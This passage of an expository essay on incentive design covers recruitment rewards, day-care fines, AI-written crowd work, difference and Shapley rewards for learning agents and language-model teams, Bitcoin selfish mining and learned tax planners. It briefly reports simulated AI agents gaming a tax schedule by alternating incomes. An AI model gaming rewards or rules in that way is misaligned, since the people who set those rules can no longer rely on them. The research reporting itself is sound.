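Babaioff, Dobzinski and colleagues (2011), in *On Bitcoin and Red Balloons*, proposed a repair. They were mainly interested in Bitcoin, where a computer that passes on news of a transaction creates rivals for the fee, but the same rule applies to balloons. Every recruiter gets the same flat sum, *b*. The chain has a maximum length, *H*, and a finder in place *l* gets

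basic prize + *b* × (*H* − *l* + 1)

If the chain is longer than *H*, nobody gets anything. With a basic prize of $2,000, a flat sum of $500 and a maximum length of four, the payments are:

| Chain | Finder gets | Real recruiters get | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finder alone | $4,000 | – | $4,000 |
| Finder and one false recruiter | $3,500 + $500 | – | $4,000 |
| Finder and one real recruiter | $3,500 | $500 | $4,000 |
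| Finder and three real recruiters | $2,500 | $1,500 | $4,000 |

Inventing a recruiter now costs the finder exactly as much as it brings in.

This protection has drawbacks. The organiser always pays the full $4,000 a balloon, whereas the MIT scheme left a little over. The person who recruits the finder gets $500 instead of $1,000. Anyone beyond the fourth place has no reason to search, and the MIT team's deepest tree had 14 levels. Allowing chains of 14 with the same flat sum would raise the cost to $9,000 a balloon (2,000 + 14 × 500).

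People might also add false names before passing the message on. Each false name would earn $500 if someone further down the chain found the balloon, but it would also use up a place, leaving fewer people who could win. Babaioff and colleagues prove that honest recruiting is the better choice if enough other people are already competing. In their model, where everyone can tell at least three others, the figures above require at least 21 separate starting points. The MIT campaign had 845 trees, so it would have easily met this requirement.

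A more serious limit is that the proof relies on people working out what others will do and expecting others to reason the same way. Babaioff and colleagues also show that once chains can reach three people, no reward scheme of this kind makes honest recruiting the best choice whatever others do. Checking identities may be simpler for an organiser who can do it. Pickard and colleagues suggest certified addresses, reputation ratings or even prosecution.

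### When payment weakens other motives

Most of the balloon hunters had no duty to help MIT, so a payment could only add to their reasons to help. When people already feel some obligation, a payment or a penalty can weaken it, an effect economists call motivation crowding-out.

The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, followed ten private centres for 20 weeks and counted the parents who came after closing time, when a teacher had to stay with their children. After four weeks, six randomly selected centres announced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for parents who were at least ten minutes late. Twelve weeks later they dropped it again. The average number of late pickups per centre each week was:

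| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without one | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is that the fine turned an obligation into a purchase. Parents who had felt bad about keeping a teacher late could now pay 10 shekels for the extra time, when a babysitter would have cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. Another is that parents learned from the fine what the penalty for lateness was. Until then they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and for all they knew the centre might expel their child. The fine suggested that 10 shekels was the worst they could expect. Either would explain why lateness stayed high after the fine ended, but only the first involves a change in motives.

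*The Second Day-Care Center Study* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2005) briefly reports a similar experiment by the same researchers at ten centres. Lateness rose under the fine and rose further after the centres removed it. The increase was greatest among families who had often been late before.

A French town got the opposite result. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents at its 32 after-school centres in January 2013. Late pickups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. The town consulted parents first and justified the fine by the trouble lateness caused the staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude a child. Deschamps and Pénin credit all these features, but the town introduced them together and had no comparison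 group, so their separate effects are unknown. The threat of exclusion fits the information explanation well, because these parents could not conclude that a fine was the worst that could happen.

In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described the day-care situation to people on Mechanical Turk and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness did not shift in the way Gneezy and Rustichini had suggested. This is a weaker test than observing real parents, since people often mispredict their own behaviour.

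The size of a payment also matters. In another experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini, which Deschamps and Pénin summarise, children collected donations for charity. The lesson was to pay enough or not at all, because a small payment can destroy more motivation than it adds.

An offer of money can also make a request look worse. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), from the University of California, Los Angeles, reports an experiment with 513 adults who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccination. One in seven were willing to be vaccinated without payment but declined when the researchers asked them to consider being paid. Thinking about payment also lowered participants' ratings of the vaccine's safety by 9 percentage points, perhaps because they took the money as a sign of risk.

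Researchers disagree about how common crowding-out is. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* cites a 2010 meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) in which payment reduced performance on interesting tasks. Esteves-Sorenson and Broce (2022), in *Do Monetary Incentives Undermine Performance on Intrinsically Enjoyable Tasks?*, object that typical experiments of this kind leave out some measures of performance and may confuse the effect of pay with other effects. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis covering 40 years, found that incentives better predict how much people do, while interest in the task better predicts how well they do it, and concluded that incentives and interest need not conflict.

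Crowding-out therefore seems to be a real risk, but it doesn't always happen. It seems most likely when a small payment replaces a duty that people already accept, or leads them to infer something discouraging about the task.

### Paying for work that AI can do

AI creates a different problem, because finished work no longer shows that a person did it. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones on two platforms in July and August 2025 and recorded keystrokes, copying and pasting. Participants received $1.25 for the five-minute version, whether or not the researchers suspected them of using AI. The researchers suspected 8% of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at academic research, and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

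The survey and the pay were the same, so the gap must come from the platforms and the people they attract. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may be a sign of coordinated work, and perhaps of the false-name problem again. Xu and Malkin could not tell for certain who used AI, so their figures for AI use are estimates, but the method is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

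They then blocked copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk. Suspected AI use fell to at least 27.5%, but 29.4% of the responses were now useless, such as "traffic jam" in answer to a question about data policy. Blocking the easiest way to use AI didn't give people a reason to answer carefully. On Prolific, the researchers asked one group not to use AI, and suspected nobody in it. That is encouraging, but they had suspected only four of the 50 people in the baseline group.

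Some researchers refuse to pay for work they suspect was written by AI. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had paid online workers for written answers. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written responses, 17 had rejected submissions and seven had withheld payment, often on unreliable evidence.

Unreliable evidence of cheating does more harm when cheating is rare. Suppose a detector flags 80% of AI-written answers and 10% of honest ones. If 8% of 1,000 answers come from AI, as on Prolific, it flags 64 AI answers and 92 honest ones. If 83.7% do, as on Mechanical Turk, it flags about 670 AI answers and only 16 honest ones. Using the detector to withhold pay on Prolific would mostly punish honest people, who would then have less reason to take part.

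It may be better to reward workers for what AI can't supply. *Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) builds on conditioned mutual information. Roughly, workers get credit when their answers match other workers' answers in ways that an AI's answers would not have predicted. The buyer needs neither the correct answers nor an AI detector. But if the AI already answers much as people do, there is little left to reward, and the buyer might as well use the AI.

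Software projects that pay for reports of security flaws have had similar trouble. Daniel Stenberg maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data. According to LWN, a news site about free software, Stenberg first required people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning offenders failed because they could open a new account the next day. The project ended its payments in early 2026 because worthless reports were overwhelming it.

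By April, Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), the project no longer received much AI-written junk. But the number of reports had doubled again, nearly all of them showed signs of AI help, and the share that described a real vulnerability had recovered to about 15–16%, according to a summary of the post. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but AI tools were also improving, so either could explain the change in quality. People sent more reports even without payments, so money was not their only motive.

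Useful bug reports still need someone to fix the flaws. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts* covers a programme that had awarded more than $1.5 million since 2012, with 80% going to people who found flaws and 20% supporting repairs. It stopped taking new submissions in spring 2026 because researchers using AI were finding flaws faster than projects could repair them. The programme was still paying mostly for discovery when repair had become the bottleneck.

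Google paid a record $17.1 million in bug bounties in 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy*, and in 2026 it kept paying but shifted its rewards towards complex flaws that still require human expertise. The new rewards should attract skilled people for as long as AI remains weak at finding such flaws, but Google will have to revise them whenever that changes.

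## Reward functions for machines that must work together

Unlike Google's bug bounties, the rewards for a team of learning machines cost nothing to pay out, and programs don't have to be persuaded to take part. Two of the conditions that limited the owner of the bookkeeping firm, budget balance and willingness to take part, therefore don't apply. The remaining problem is to choose private rewards that make the whole system do well when every agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. Wolpert and Tumer (1999) posed this problem at NASA's Ames Research Center in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*.

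The system does well when the collective objective, G, is high. G is the designer's score for the whole system. In traffic, it could be minus the total travel time of all cars. Wolpert and Tumer also had in mind satellites, planetary rovers and data networks, where a central computer often can't direct every part.

Even when private rewards add up to G, the reward for the whole system, machines that each maximise their own reward can fail to maximise G. For example, drivers' travel times add up to the total travel time, yet drivers who each minimise their own time still produce traffic jams.

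### Two tests for a private reward

Wolpert and Tumer judge a reward by two properties:

- **Factored:** if one agent changes its action and the others don't, its reward rises exactly when G rises.
- **Learnable:** the reward depends mainly on the agent's own action, so training can pick out which of its choices were good.

A selfish reward, such as a car's own travel time, is fairly learnable but not factored, because a car can shorten its own trip by one minute while delaying others by ten. A shared team reward, which gives every agent G itself, is factored by definition. But in a large system it is hard to learn from, because an agent can't easily separate the effect of its own action from the effects of all the others.

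The difference reward keeps most of both properties. Agent *i* receives

*Dᵢ* = G(everyone's actions) − G(everyone's actions except *i*'s)

The second term is the same whatever *i* does, so any choice that changes *Dᵢ* changes G by the same amount. That makes the reward factored. The subtraction also removes the parts of G that *i* does not affect, which makes the reward more learnable than G. Wolpert and Tumer called it the "wonderful life utility", after Frank Capra's film about a man who sees what his town would have been like without him.

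A reward can't always be both factored and free of noise from other agents' actions. If the best action for one agent depends on what the others do, a factored reward has to depend on the others too, so it includes some of that noise.

### Ten cars and two roads

Suppose ten self-driving cars make the same trip every morning. Road A takes *n* minutes when *n* cars use it, and road B always takes 10.5 minutes.

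With selfish rewards, all ten cars take road A, because it takes only 10 minutes even when full. Their total travel time is 100 minutes. If one car moved to B, the other nine would save a minute each and the total would fall to 91.5, but selfish training discourages the move because that car would lose half a minute.

The difference reward compares the total with and without each car. With *n* cars on A, the total is *n*² + 10.5 × (10 − *n*). Taking one car off A reduces *n*² to (*n* − 1)², so that car's difference reward is −(*n*² − (*n* − 1)²), or −(2*n* − 1). Taking a car off B removes only its own 10.5 minutes, so its reward is −10.5.

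| Cars on A | Minutes on A | Difference reward on A | Difference reward on B | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | −7 | −10.5 | 79 |
| 5 | 5 | −9 | −10.5 | 77.5 |
| 6 | 6 | −11 | −10.5 | 78 |
| 10 | 10 | −19 | – | 100 |

The fifth car on A gets −9, which is better than the −10.5 for taking B, but a sixth would get −11. So five cars take A and five take B, and the total is 77.5 minutes, the lowest possible.

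The team reward is also highest at this split, but a car can learn the wrong thing from it before the cars get there. Suppose seven cars are on A one day, for a total of 80.5 minutes. The next morning, one of them moves to B and two others move from B to A, which leaves eight cars on A and a total of 85 minutes. The car that moved to B gets a lower team reward than the day before, even though its move kept the total from reaching 91.5 minutes. Its difference reward rises from −13 to −10.5, and would have done so whatever the other cars did.

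### The bar experiment

Wolpert and Tumer tested all three kinds of reward on a puzzle by the economist Brian Arthur, about people who enjoy a bar unless it is too crowded. In their version, 168 simulated agents each picked one of seven nights every week, based only on their past rewards. A night with *y* agents was worth *y* × *e*^(−*y*/6), which is highest when six agents come. G was the sum of these values over all nights.

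There are far too many agents for all seven nights to be good, so the best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh. The formula gives that week a value of about 13.2, compared with 3.1 if the agents spread out evenly.

The selfish reward gave each agent an equal share of its night's value. Results were poor and got worse as the agents learned. An agent on the packed night can get a larger share by moving to a quiet one, so agents keep moving until every night is overcrowded. With the difference reward, an agent on the packed night gets almost exactly zero. If it became the seventh visitor to a quiet night, it would get slightly less than zero for lowering that night's value, so it has no reason to move.

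The team reward also led to the best arrangement, but it took 6,500 weeks, more than 30 times as long as the difference reward. In an easier version, where only one night counted, it took 1,250 weeks, five times as long as the difference reward. Wolpert and Tumer deliberately used a very primitive learning method, and a better one might have narrowed these gaps. They also found that the team reward worked well with few agents and less well as the number grew, which fits their explanation that the effect of each agent's own actions is hard to detect among the effects of all the others'.

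The same approach worked on a simulated data network. *Avoiding Braess' Paradox through Collective Intelligence* reports that routers that always chose the shortest path had costs up to 32% higher than routers trained this way, even though the shortest-path routers had more information. The trained routers also avoided Braess's paradox.

### A toll for machines

The difference reward on road A, −(2*n* − 1), penalizes a car for its own travel time of *n* minutes and for the *n* − 1 minutes of delay it causes, since each of the other *n* − 1 cars on A loses one minute. A human driver who paid a toll worth *n* − 1 minutes would therefore face the same choice as the trained car.

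*Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017) traces this toll to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920, and cites work from 1956 showing that it makes the best traffic pattern an equilibrium. *Reinforcement Learning-based Sequential Route Recommendation for System-Optimal Traffic Assignment* (2025) uses the same sum as the reward for a program that recommends routes. Its formula gives −2*n* for road A instead of −(2*n* − 1) because it treats traffic as a continuous flow rather than as separate cars.

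A toll that a city sets in advance depends on a forecast of how many people will drive. Suppose the city expects three drivers in the two-road example and charges the equivalent of two minutes on A. If ten drivers turn up, eight take A, and the total is 85 minutes, well above the best possible. A difference reward that the designer computes after the trip doesn't need a forecast, because it uses the actual number of cars.

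In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) tested such a reward in simulations of the street networks of Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. In the main Ingolstadt test, 40% of 1,035 vehicles became self-driving after the human drivers had settled into their habits. The reward penalized each self-driving car for its own travel time plus a weight times the delay it caused others. A weight of 0 makes the car selfish, and a weight of 1 gives the full difference reward.

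When the self-driving cars had selfish rewards, human drivers' trips became 1.7% longer than before the cars arrived. With a weight of 0.1 on the social term, human drivers' trips became only 1.1% longer, and the average saving across all vehicles rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The self-driving cars also gained slightly from the social term, but the gain was far smaller than the variation between runs.

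Raising the weight to 0.2 helped human drivers slightly more but cut the overall saving to about 0.4%. In Provins, a weight of 1 was also worse for traffic as a whole than a small weight. This doesn't fit the theory well, because 1 is the weight that makes the reward factored for total travel time. The reward may be less learnable at that weight. Removing one car slightly changes the travel times of many others, and the sum of those changes is probably a much noisier signal than the car's own travel time.

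### Shapley values

Difference rewards can look unfair as a way to share credit. Suppose two agents check the bookkeeping firm's accounts and both find the same error, and finding it is worth 1 to the firm. If either agent had been absent, the other would still have found the error, so each gets a difference reward of 0 even though together they earned 1.

Lloyd Shapley, an American mathematician and economist, proposed another rule in 1953. Imagine that the team assembles one agent at a time, and note how much the team's value *v* rises when agent *i* joins. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over every possible order of joining:

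φᵢ = average of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)], where *S* is the set of agents who joined before *i*

Two agents can join a team in only two orders, and *Shapley-Coop* (2025) works through a two-agent case. In the accounts example, whichever agent joins first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each gets one half. Shapley values always add up to what the whole team achieved. An agent's value can also be negative, which means that the team does better without that agent, as *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) points out.

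But fair shares don't always guide choices well. Suppose one of the two agents could instead have checked another file and found a smaller error, worth 0.4, which would have brought the firm's total gain to 1.4. Shapley credit gives the agent 0.5 for the duplicate and 0.4 for the new error, so it favours the duplicate. The difference reward is 0 for the duplicate and 0.4 for the new error.

The two-road example has the same problem. The *n* cars on A spend *n*² minutes in total and are interchangeable, so each car's Shapley share is *n* minutes, which is its own travel time. Training the ten cars on Shapley credit would therefore be the same as training them on the selfish reward, and all ten would end up on A.

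Shapley values also take a lot of computation. Difference rewards for ten agents require the value of the full team and of ten teams with one member missing. Exact Shapley values require the value of every possible subset, of which there are 1,024 for ten agents and more than a billion for thirty. In practice, designers usually estimate Shapley values from a sample or use something simpler.

### Training teams of language models

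Language-model agents usually work together by writing messages, and during training a program scores the team's answer. The simplest method gives that score to every message in the run. A useless message in a successful run then gets the same score as the decisive one, so weak agents can go unnoticed, as weak workers can when people are paid for their team's results.

*Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of assigning credit on a task in which agents search shared documents for pairs of statements that contradict each other. The team's answer combines all the pairs its members report. Under Shapley credit, agents that report the same correct pair split the credit for it, and a wrong pair counts against the agent that reported it. The full reward also gives a quarter of the weight to the team's score, and passes half of any positive credit on to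 agents whose messages the reporting agent cited.

The scores below are for teams of four small models, tested on new material after 40 training steps. Precision is the share of reported pairs that were real contradictions, recall is the share of real contradictions that the team found, and F1 combines the two.

| Reward in training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.3% | 6.2% | 10.5% |
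| Own success | 12.2% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| Team reward | 15.3% | 8.3% | 10.9% |
| Shapley credit | 58.4% | 9.2% | 15.9% |

Agents trained on their own success or on the team reward reported many more wrong pairs, and only Shapley credit raised precision above the untrained level. The pattern was similar with eight agents, but F1 rose much less, from 19.5% to 20.1%. Even the best of these teams missed most of the contradictions. The comparison by He and colleagues also didn't include a plain difference reward, so it doesn't show whether the averaging in Shapley's formula was necessary.

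Credit is easy to compute in this task because a program can delete one agent's pairs from the list and score it again. It is harder in most teams, where a message also changes what other agents write afterwards. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) covers teams in which a planner assigns subtasks to workers that search the web or run code. The method values a worker by hiding that worker's contribution and checking whether the team still gets the right answer. In one example, a worker looked up a historical percentage and the team correctly answered 92%. Without the worker's reply, the planner guessed 85%, so the worker earned full credit.

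The paper calls this Shapley credit, but it is a difference reward, because it is calculated by removing one agent at a time from the full team. Adding this credit to a shared reward raised accuracy on MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, from 47.0% to 50.8%. The test had only 200 questions, so the gain amounts to seven or eight more correct answers, and some of it may be luck. Training time per batch roughly doubled, from 684 to 1,345 seconds. In the trained teams, about 13% of calls to workers helped and 4% did harm, so most made no difference to the answer.

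Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object to measuring an agent's value by removing it. Without its message, the agents downstream face a situation they would rarely or never meet in normal work. The result measures the value of having the agent at all, but training requires comparing the message it wrote with another it could have written.

The C3 method compares messages directly. It goes back to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitutes an alternative, and lets the rest of the team finish. It does this several times for each alternative and compares the average final scores. In the main experiment, one agent planned how to solve a maths problem and another wrote the solution. C3 drew two plans for each problem and four solutions for each plan.

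Chen and colleagues trained such pairs five times with each method. On the MATH500 test, pairs trained with C3 solved 82.8% of the problems, compared with 74.5% for pairs trained on one shared score per run. Pairs trained with a critic, a model that learns to predict how valuable each decision is, solved 69.3%. On an easier set of school problems, pairs trained with C3 and pairs trained on the shared score both solved 93.4%.

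Running the alternatives may have helped because it ranked messages more accurately than a trained critic did. In a separate check, Chen and colleagues ranked alternative messages using 16 fresh reruns of each and treated this ranking as a reference. C3's ranking from four reruns had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, close to the 0.73 between two such references. A critic trained on the same data reached only 0.29.

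The large gain on MATH500 came with a tight limit on answer length. With a longer limit and a different mix of tests, C3 improved on the starting model by 2.3 points on average and the critic by 1.2. This comparison used only one trained model for each method.

### What the designer has to know

All of these rewards depend on having a G worth raising. Wolpert and Tumer note that an economy has no built-in objective. An analyst could choose gross domestic product as G, but agents with well-designed difference rewards would then pursue it regardless of what it leaves out.

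Even a standard score such as F1 can be a poor G, because it can rise without the output becoming more useful to someone who has to check the reported pairs by hand. He and colleagues prove that reporting one more pair raises the expected F1 whenever the pair's chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 10.5%, that threshold is just over 5%, so reporting a pair that is 90% likely to be wrong still raises the expected F1. This helps to explain how team-reward training could halve the four-agent team's precision while F1 rose slightly.

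The designer also has to work out what would have happened if the agent had been absent or had acted differently. In the bar experiment this took only subtraction, because each agent needed to know only the attendance on its own night. But that shortcut assumes that agents don't change each other's choices. Wolpert and Tumer built a second simulation that broke this assumption by making some agents attend on whatever night a leader chose. When the designer's guess about who followed whom was wrong, the difference reward led to poor results that got worse with time. After 500 weeks, a program corrected the guesses by checking which agents' attendance tended to match, and performance quickly rose to the best possible level.

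When subtraction isn't enough to isolate an agent's effect, researchers have to rerun the simulation without that agent. For the 414 self-driving cars in Ingolstadt, this meant more than four million extra simulations over 10,000 days of training. Psarou and colleagues cut this by about 40% by computing the social term only for the cars whose choices mattered most, and kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

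Rerunning text takes less computation, though researchers disagree about how much of a burden it is. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes the straightforward version as too computationally demanding for long texts, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, notes that C3 needs more computation as the length of a run and the number of messages grow. Chen and colleagues reply that C3 reruns only what comes after the message in question. Their two plans and eight solutions require ten messages, while eight separate runs of the same pair would require sixteen.

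That saving was found with a team of two. To test longer chains, Chen and colleagues split the reruns into halves and checked whether both halves ranked the first agent's alternatives in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 with two agents but only 0.01 with ten. In the ten-agent chain, the first message hardly affected the final score, so detecting differences between the alternatives would take many more reruns.

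An exact rerun also requires a record of everything that affects what happens next. Chen and colleagues' maths teams meet this condition, because each agent reads only the task, fixed instructions and earlier messages. The condition fails when an agent in the bookkeeping firm emails a client, because nobody can restore the client to the state they were in before reading the email.

Human drivers cause a further difficulty in mixed traffic because they adapt to the self-driving cars. Psarou and colleagues fixed the human drivers' habits before training began, so the self-driving cars learned among people who never responded to them. Real drivers would notice when a road became quicker and start using it.

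The owners of the machines may object as well. Suppose five of the ten cars in the two-road example have human drivers, who take the quicker road. All five choose A, and the difference reward then sends the five machines to B. The total is still the optimal 77.5 minutes, but passengers in the self-driving cars spend 10.5 minutes on the road while the human drivers spend 5. A passenger who could switch the car to a selfish setting would arrive in 6. In Ingolstadt, when only the most influential tenth of the self-driving cars had the social term in their reward, their trips were 0.2% longer than before automation, while those of the selfish self-driving cars were 4.2% shorter.

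## Rules that adjust the incentives of people and machines together

In the two-road example, a toll that the city sets in advance fails when the forecast is wrong. The city could let the toll follow the traffic instead. Suppose ten cars make the trip, the toll on road A starts at the equivalent of two minutes, and the city adds a minute after any day on which more than five cars used A:

| Day | Toll on A (minutes) | Cars on A | Total travel time (minutes) |
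|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 85 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 78 |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | 77.5 |

The city reaches the best traffic pattern on the fourth day without forecasting anything. It measures what drivers do and uses a rule to set a new toll from the measurement, and the drivers' response changes the next measurement. The same rule works for human drivers and for self-driving cars that count the toll as lost time. Economists use the word "mechanism" for a rule that turns what agents do or report into outcomes and payments.

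This toll changes, but the formula that sets it is fixed. To train a learned rule instead, the designer chooses a score for the whole system, and a program tries many ways of setting payments, usually in a simulation, and keeps those that raise the score. A learned rule can take much more into account than a fixed formula, which corrects only what its author thought to measure. But a learned rule is harder to check, may be hard to explain, and depends on how closely the simulated people it trained on resemble real ones.

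### Bitcoin's fixed formula

Bitcoin, a digital currency with no central bank, runs on a fixed formula. *Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) describes how Bitcoin pays people to keep its records. Operators called miners run computers that compete to solve a puzzle by trial and error. The first to solve it adds a block of transactions to a public log, the blockchain, and collects the block reward. The reward is newly created coins, currently 3.125 bitcoins, plus fees from users. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its computing power.

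The protocol aims for one block every ten minutes, so it has to make the puzzle harder when miners add machines. After every 2,016 blocks, which should take two weeks, each computer in the network recalculates the difficulty:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ time the last 2,016 blocks took)

Suppose a miner has 1% of all computing power, and the other miners then buy enough machines to double the total:

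| | Minutes per block | Time for 2,016 blocks | This miner's blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 | 14 days | 1.44 |
| After the doubling | 5 | 7 days | 1.44 |
| After the adjustment | 10 | 14 days | 0.72 |

The miner loses nothing until the difficulty doubles, and then loses half its income. The network runs twice as many machines for the same number of coins. Each miner who expands gains largely at the others' expense, as the balloon hunters did when they recruited friends. One benefit of the extra machines is that an attacker would need more computing power to overpower the honest miners.

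The loop also works in reverse. When mining pays too little, some miners switch off their machines, new blocks arrive more slowly, and the next adjustment makes the puzzle easier. EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that difficulty fell by about 20% between October 2025 and June 2026 before partly recovering. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that difficulty rose by 7.61% on 27 November 2026, which cut the pay for a given amount of computing power by 7.08%.

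The formula is slow in an emergency because it adjusts the difficulty after a set number of blocks rather than a set number of days. If 90% of the computing power vanished overnight, the next 2,016 blocks could take up to 20 weeks. *Difficulty Adjustment* explains that a single adjustment can change the difficulty by at most a factor of four, so blocks would still take 25 minutes each for another five weeks. Nothing that severe has happened to Bitcoin. John D. Cook's *bitcoin mining difficulty* (2026) describes how computing power dropped sharply when China cracked down on mining in 2021, and the difficulty then fell too.

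### Selfish mining

The difficulty formula controls how fast blocks arrive, but doesn't ensure that miners follow the rest of the protocol. They are supposed to publish each block at once and build on the longest chain they know of. Blocks outside the longest chain earn nothing. Eyal and Sirer showed that a pool, a group of miners who share their income, can earn more than its fair share by keeping blocks secret. Bitcoin is therefore not incentive-compatible. The strategy, called selfish mining, works like this:

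1. The pool finds a block, tells nobody, and starts on the next one. The other miners go on extending the public chain.
2. If the pool finds a second block before the others find any, it keeps mining in secret. Once the others come within one block of its lead, it publishes its whole chain. Everyone switches to that chain because it is longer, and the blocks the others found in the meantime earn nothing.
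3. If the others find a block while the pool is only one ahead, the pool publishes its block immediately. Two chains of equal length then compete, and the next block decides between them.

The third case is the risky one for the pool. The outcome depends on γ, the share of other miners who build on the pool's block during a tie. If α is the pool's share of computing power, selfish mining pays when

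α > (1 − γ) / (3 − 2γ)

The threshold is one third if nobody else backs the pool's block, a quarter if half of them do, and zero if all of them do. Eyal and Sirer's revenue formula gives the pool these shares of all rewards:

| Pool's computing power | γ = 0 | γ = ½ | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.0% | 18.2% | 23.5% |
| 30% | 27.3% | 32.7% | 38.1% |
| 40% | 48.4% | 52.6% | 56.7% |

The gain from selfish mining depends on the difficulty adjustment. A pool with 40% of the mining power, whose blocks get no support from other miners in ties, would earn the reward for 40 of every 100 blocks if it mined honestly. If it mines selfishly, only about 70 of every 100 blocks end up in the final chain, and 34 of those belong to the pool. So at first the pool loses money, though the others lose more. But the chain is now growing too slowly, so the formula makes the puzzle about 30% easier, just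 as it would if machines had left the network. Miners then add 100 blocks to the final chain in the time that 70 took before, and 48 of them are the pool's.

Eyal and Sirer warned that a pool could push γ close to 1 by flooding the network with fake participants that pass on its blocks first, much as false recruiters could have claimed the balloon prize. They proposed that miners choose at random between chains of equal length, which would set γ at one half and the threshold at a quarter. They also predicted that miners would keep joining a successful selfish pool until the pool controlled the currency. Thirteen years later, this hasn't happened to Bitcoin, perhaps because miners own expensive machines that would lose their value if people stopped trusting the currency.

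A smaller currency, Monero, faced a public attempt at selfish mining in 2025. Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, found that the attackers disrupted the network but earned no more than they would have by mining honestly. So a flaw in an incentive can do damage even when exploiting it isn't profitable, if someone has another reason to try.

### Tax rates from a simulated economy

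Learned rules have so far governed simulations and small experiments, not currencies. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a program, called the planner, to set income taxes in a small simulated world. Four or ten AI agents gather wood and stone, trade, and build houses for money, and some earn more from building than others. At the start of every tax year, the planner sets the rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the agents in equal shares. Each agent learns to raise its own after-tax income while avoiding labour, and the planner learns to raise a measure of social welfare.

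Learning is unstable when the agents and the planner that sets their taxes learn at the same time, because each has to keep adjusting to changes in the other. Zheng and colleagues therefore let the agents practise under random taxes before the planner began to learn.

They compared the result with a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rates for an economy where everyone makes a single decision. In such an economy, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In the larger world with four agents, its rates scored 8% higher than the formula's on one measure of welfare and 12% higher on another, equality multiplied by total income. With ten agents, the gains were 2% and 8.6%.

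The formula did worse partly because it assumes that one person's response to taxes doesn't affect anyone else. In the simulation, a higher tax on the best builder also reduced the incomes of the two least skilled agents, who earned far too little to be in that tax bracket. The builder built less and so bought less wood and stone from them.

The agents also learned to avoid tax. Suppose the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins a year and 20% on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, but one that earns 200 in the first year and nothing in the second pays 60. The most skilled agents similarly alternated between high and low incomes. The planner still outperformed the alternatives, because it had trained against agents that did this.

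An earlier version of the work, *The AI Economist* (2020), also tested a learned tax on people. In simulation, the planner's taxes had scored 16% higher than the Saez formula on equality times total income. For the human trial, the researchers used one fixed tax schedule from training, so the planner did not adapt to the participants. Groups of four people recruited on Mechanical Turk played five-minute games for real money. The researchers disabled trading because they couldn't build a usable interface for it, and divided the income-bracket thresholds by three because people produced less than the AI agents.

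With people, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez formula on equality times total income, so the 16% advantage did not carry over. In a second batch of games, the learned schedule beat every alternative on a measure that gives more weight to poorer players. People also blocked one another's access to resources and trapped rivals in corners, which the AI agents had not done. It is encouraging that the schedule worked at all under these conditions, but the game left out trade, so it couldn't test the main thing the simulation added to the older theory. Zheng and colleagues say the results are not ready for real policy.

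### A redistribution rule that people voted for

The tax planner was trained on agents that pursue only their own income. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) trained their planner on imitations of people and rewarded it for winning votes.

In their game, four players receive coins each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a rule then divides it. If the rule divides it equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4, so everyone is tempted to let the others pay. The players may also start unequal. Suppose one has ten coins and puts in five, while the other three have two coins each and put in both. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three familiar principles divide it very differently:

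| Principle | Richer player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in | 8.0 | 3.2 |
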